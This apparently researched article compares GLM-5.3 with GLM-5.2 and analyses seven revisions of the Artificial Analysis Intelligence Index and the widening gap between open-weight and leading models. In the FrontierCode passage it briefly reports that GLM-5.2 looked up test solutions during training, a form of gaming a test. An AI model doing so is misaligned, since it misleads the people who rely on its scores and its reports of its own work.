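On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a further-trained version of GLM-5.2's base model. IT之家's *智谱正式发布GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained for much longer and used dozens of times as many environments for long tasks.

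The table shows part of Z.ai's comparison of the two models, as SemiAnalysis collected it. The last column is GLM-5.3's odds of success divided by GLM-5.2's.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | 4.6 | 28.3 | 8.2 |
| AutomationBench | 26.2 | 48.2 | 2.6 |
| DeepSWE | 46.2 | 66.9 | 2.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 81.0 | 88.2 | 1.8 |
| Agents' Last Exam | 23.8 | 28.5 | 1.3 |

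On GDPval-AA v2, Z.ai lists GLM-5.3 at 1769 and GLM-5.2 at 1508. Judges should therefore prefer GLM-5.3's work in about 82% of comparisons.

The 50% in the headline of TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) is a relative gain on Z.ai's own private test, where the success rate rose from 23.4% to 34.5%.

Artificial Analysis scored GLM-5.3 at 60 on 18 August, level with Kimi K3. Kimi K3's rise from 57 in July may be due to a regrading in early August, in which the largest gain was 2.7 points. Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5 led with 63, as Artificial Analysis had reported on 6 August.

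According to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)*, GLM-5.3 cost $0.68 per task, about twice GLM-5.2's $0.32 in July. Z.ai had not changed its prices per token. The company also offered GLM-5.3-Flash, which scored 57 at $0.09 per task (Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3-Flash*). That was six points more than GLM-5.2 for less than a third of the cost.

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to evaluate the model's safety and strengthen its safeguards. It had reason to be cautious, because the model had become much better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, the oldest dating from 1981. 凤凰网科技's *智谱GLM-5.3上线* (2026) gave the planned release date as Friday, 28 August. The weights were out by 27 October, when Artificial Analysis counted GLM-5.3 among the models with released weights.

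Artificial Analysis now marks GLM-5.2 as deprecated, recommends GLM-5.3 instead, and measures the older model's speed every 18 hours rather than every six. It used GLM-5.2 in October to test a new NVIDIA server, and 16 providers still offered the model in mid-November, compared with at least eight at launch. But by then its output price of $4.40 per million tokens was more than twice the median of $1.84 for comparable models.

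### Seven revisions of the index

Between August and November, Artificial Analysis revised the index seven times. Version 4.1.1 introduced new graders and moved most scores by less than a point. Versions 4.2 and 4.3 in September and version 5.0 on 27 October made larger changes. The table shows each component's weight as a percentage, from Artificial Analysis's published version history.

| Component | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
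|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA | 20 | 10 | 10 | – |
| AA-Briefcase | – | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| τ³-Banking | 14 | 5 | – | – |
| AutomationBench-AA | – | – | 5 | 5 |
| GDP.pdf | – | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 16 | 10 | – | – |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | – | – | 10 | 10 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | – | – | – | 15 |
| SciCode | 8 | 10 | 10 | – |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | – | – | – | 15 |
| CritPt | 6 | 10 | 10 | 10 (harder subset) |
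| GPQA Diamond | 6 | – | – | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 12 | 10 | 10 | 10 (HLE-Diamond) |
| AA-Omniscience | 12 | 15 | 15 | 15 (revised) |
| AA-LCR | 6 | 5 | 5 | – |
| **Private questions or withheld answers** | **18** | **40** | **45** | **60** |

When it announced version 4.2, Artificial Analysis (2026) said it wanted more realistic tasks and more private test sets "to prevent gaming". It had kept the index stable during the summer's launches but decided that models were improving too fast to wait for version 5.

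AA-Briefcase, on which GLM-5.2 had come third in June, had the largest weight in version 4.2. Its 91 tasks belong to four simulated business projects that each last several weeks and come with thousands of files. A model has up to 500 turns and no internet access, so it has to find what it needs in old emails, spreadsheets and interview transcripts.

GDP.pdf has 100 tasks based on 4,592 pages of professional documents. An answer must meet every criterion that experts wrote for it to pass, so even GPT-6 Astra, the best model in September, passed only 33.2% of the tasks. In AutomationBench-AA, added in version 4.3, a model carries out office routines in simulated versions of programs such as Gmail and Salesforce. It scores zero on a task if it breaks a rule, however much of the work it completes.

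With these changes, GLM-5.2 would have scored roughly 41 to 44 on version 4.2, compared with 51 on version 4.1. Its June results, multiplied by the version 4.2 weights, add up to about 41 without GDP.pdf. Matching GPT-6 Astra on GDP.pdf would have added another three points. The estimate is rough because Artificial Analysis also adjusted the scales of its Elo ratings in September.

One of those adjustments removed the human baseline of 1000 on GDPval-AA v2, which had made GLM-5.2's result easy to interpret. In version 4.3.2, Artificial Analysis instead anchored the scale by setting a DeepSeek model's score at 1600.

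### What version 5.0 changed

Version 5.0 keeps none of the June index's tests in their original form. Artificial Analysis dropped GDPval-AA from the index and now runs it only as a separate test. GLM-5.2 had come closest to the US models on that test, where it matched GPT-5.5 and earned a fifth of its 51 index points.

FrontierCode 2.0, a private test by the company Cognition, makes up 15% of the new version. A model has to make 132 changes to real open-source programs, and the test measures whether each program's maintainers would accept them. Automated tests and an AI judge apply criteria that Cognition developed with maintainers. An attempt scores zero if it fails any essential check, or if a scan of the transcript shows that the model looked up the solution, as GLM-5.2 had done in training.

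Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 research tasks from fields such as biology, physics and earth science, which a model carries out at the command line in up to 1,000 steps. The new CritPt subset has 40 physics problems. Artificial Analysis removed the other 30 because seven leading models had solved them in every attempt.

HLE-Diamond contains 1,000 revised questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and 272 of them come with an image. The index previously used only questions without images. Text-only models see only the words but are scored on all 1,000 questions. GLM-5.3 is text-only like its predecessor, so it can lose up to two points compared with a model that answers the image questions as well as Claude Opus 5.5 answers the whole test.

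The only later revision, version 5.0.1 in November, improved the grading of CritPt.

### The gap widens

On version 4.3, the best open-weight model was three points behind the leader. On version 5.0 the gap was 12 points, with Claude Opus 5.5 scoring 58 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro scoring 46, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Moonshot had announced Kimi K3.1 Pro three days earlier but had not released its weights. Among models that people could download, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored highest with 32 points each, 26 behind the leader. Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest of Anthropic's current models, scored 36.

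The increase from three points to 12 is a fair measure of the new tests' effect, because both figures count the best open-weight model whether or not its weights had been released. The increase from three to 26 also reflects a stricter rule about which models count.

GLM-5.3 fell further behind partly because it was being compared with a newer model. It was three points behind Claude Opus 5 in August and 26 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 in October. On version 4.2, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored four points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, so a new generation added a few points on the older tests. The harder tests probably account for most of the remaining gap.

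GLM-5.2 has no published score on version 5. In mid-November, Artificial Analysis listed its result on version 5.0.1 as not available. Many other models also lack a version 5 score. Raschka, who keeps a gallery of language models, found on 2 November that only 15 of the 87 models with a page on the Artificial Analysis website had a total for version 5.0.

GLM-5.2 would almost certainly have scored below GLM-5.3's 32, at about 20 by a rough calculation. Its June results on AA-Omniscience and AA-Briefcase would add about six points each, and HLE-Diamond perhaps three. The remaining components make up 60% of the index. GLM-5.2 solved 4.6% of tasks on Terminal-Bench 3.0, and most open-weight models solved under 10% on Terminal-Bench-Science. If it averaged between 5% and 15% on the remaining components, they would add three to nine points, for a total of 18 to 24.

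### Tuning to public questions or harder tasks

杨 (2026), in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, linked the wider gap to the index's move from public to private questions and its greater weight on practical agentic work. The first change suggests that developers of open-weight models may have tuned them to public tests, making their earlier scores too high. The second suggests that the models may always have been further behind, but the older tests were too easy to show it.

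If tuning is the main cause, open-weight models should fall furthest behind on private tests and keep up on public ones. If difficulty is the main cause, they should trail on hard tests of both kinds, and the gaps between the US models should also widen.

The table compares Claude Opus 5.5 with Kimi K3.1 Pro on the components with known scores. The Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores come from *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026).

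| Component | Questions | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Ratio of odds | Lead in index points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Diamond | Public | 68% | 37% | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Public | 59% | 34% | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Private | 46% | 25.5% | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| CritPt, harder subset | Private | 61% | 45% | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Public | 66.4% | 65.7% | 1.0 | 0.1 |
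| The other four tests | Mostly private | | | | About 0.4 |
| **Total** | | **58** | **46** | | **12** |

These results do not fit tuning as the main explanation. Kimi K3.1 Pro was furthest behind on HLE-Diamond, whose questions come from a set that has been public for more than a year. It was closer on both private tests. The other four tests, AA-Briefcase, AutomationBench-AA, AA-Omniscience and GDP.pdf, are all private except GDP.pdf. They have a combined weight of 40% but contribute only about half a point to the gap. Rounding in the published totals could raise that to about one and a half points, still an average difference of less than four percentage points.

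DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also did relatively well on private questions. It scored 28% on FrontierCode 2.0, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 25.7% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna at 25.2%, although Gemini 4 Argon scored 18 points more than DeepSeek on the index overall. DeepSeek's weak point was the public Terminal-Bench-Science, where it solved 13%. That test accounted for almost seven index points of its gap to Claude Opus 5.5, while FrontierCode accounted for fewer than three.

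The best evidence for tuning is the contrast between scores on the two Terminal-Bench tests, which both run at the command line with the same harness. Kimi K3.1 Pro led all models on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in Artificial Analysis' own runs, with 67%, but scored half that on Terminal-Bench-Science. Claude Opus 5.5 scored only about seven percentage points lower on the science test, and GPT-6 Astra scored slightly higher on it. Terminal-Bench 4.0 had been available since at least September. Terminal-Bench-Science is also public, but it is in its first release, so developers had probably had little time to train on it.

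This could be because Kimi K3.1 Pro trained heavily on tasks like those in Terminal-Bench 4.0. But it also trailed on HLE-Diamond and CritPt, which require a lot of scientific knowledge, so it may just be weaker at science.

The scores of individual US models strengthen the case for difficulty. A model has the same training at low and maximum effort, so tuning to public questions cannot easily explain a change in the gap between its two scores. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gained 20 points from low to maximum effort on version 4.3 and 29 points on version 5.0. GPT-6.1 Sol's gap grew from 10 points to 20. The new tests therefore stretched the scale by a factor of about 1.5 to 2.

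Removing easy questions can widen the gap between models' scores, as it did with the CritPt subset. GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on the 40 harder problems and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 45%, a gap of 27 percentage points. If both models could also solve the 30 problems that Artificial Analysis removed, the gap on the full set of 70 would be about 15 points.

Stretching explains only part of the increase. It would turn a three-point gap into one of about five or six points, or perhaps eight if the original figure was rounded down, but not 12. The change of subjects probably explains much of the rest. Version 5.0 gives more weight to scientific research, where Kimi K3.1 Pro is weak, and none to GDPval-AA.

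Some tuning may have contributed as well. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) tested the effect of leaving out benchmarks with signs of contamination, meaning that test questions may have entered the training data. The ranking of models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998, but the distances between them changed enough to alter his estimate of how fast AI prices were falling by 0.49 log points a year. So contamination could still have made the earlier gap too small, even though Kimi K3.1 Pro remained the best open-weight model on version 5.0.

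On balance, harder tasks and a different mix of subjects explain most of the widening. The three-point gap probably understated how much the models differ on difficult work, but the component results give little reason to think that open-weight developers had narrowed the gap by training on the questions.

### The standings in December

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 5 November, as it had promised, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported it the same day. The release reduced the gap for downloadable models to 12 points, after nine days at 26 points.

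The table gives selected scores from the full ranking of 27 October, updated for the release of the weights.

| Model | Developer | Weights available | Version 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | Anthropic | No | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | OpenAI | No | 57 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (max) | OpenAI | No | 55 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | Google | No | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | Since 5 November | 46 |
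| Claude Haiku 5.5 (max) | Anthropic | No | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max) | DeepSeek | Yes | 32 |
| GLM-5.3 (max) | Z.ai | Yes | 32 |
| GLM-5.2 (max) | Z.ai | Yes | No score |

The regrading in version 5.0.1 may have changed some of these scores slightly, and the order at the top had probably changed again by December. The open-weight ranking is likely to be more stable. Cornelißen reported in November that the next large models from Z.ai and Moonshot, GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4, would probably arrive later than expected.

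Kimi K3.1 Pro leads GLM-5.3 by 14 points, twice GLM-5.2's lead in June, though on a scale that spreads models further apart. But it is much harder to run. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion of them on each token, compared with 40 billion for the GLM models. According to 问舟, the weights take up about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed to half a byte per parameter. For an organisation with a single server, GLM-5.3 may still be the better choice.

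Kimi K3.1 Pro also ranks well behind the leaders in real use. Agent Arena uses signs such as praise, complaints, corrections and failed commands to estimate how much each model improves the outcome of users' own tasks. In more than 17,500 sessions, Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models but 13th overall. Developers cannot train on these tasks in advance, so the result supports the view that the gap is real, although the ranking may exaggerate it because the same model can have multiple entries.

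### The Progress Index

Artificial Analysis introduced a separate Progress Index alongside version 5.0 because the Intelligence Index cannot show how models have improved over time. Globaia, which publishes a chart of AI progress, used the Intelligence Index until November. It switched to an index from Epoch AI because version 5 "re-scored only the newest models" (Globaia).

The Progress Index uses item response theory, which CAISI also used to compare GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2. Artificial Analysis describes the index as a single scale for comparing models released years apart. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 were both tested on version 4.1, and GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 were both tested on version 5.0, so the method can use these overlaps to estimate the gap between GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5.

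Artificial Analysis now uses the Progress Index for its charts of open-weight and proprietary models over time (Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*), but it did not state a value for GLM-5.2 when it announced the index. However, GLM-5.3 beat GLM-5.2 on every test in Z.ai's comparison, so any reasonable estimate of this kind will place GLM-5.2 below its successor, and further below Kimi K3.1 Pro and the leading US models.

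The size of the gap between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 is less certain. In Z.ai's results, GLM-5.3's advantage was much larger on Terminal-Bench 3.0 than on Agents' Last Exam, so the estimate will depend on which tests are used to compare them.
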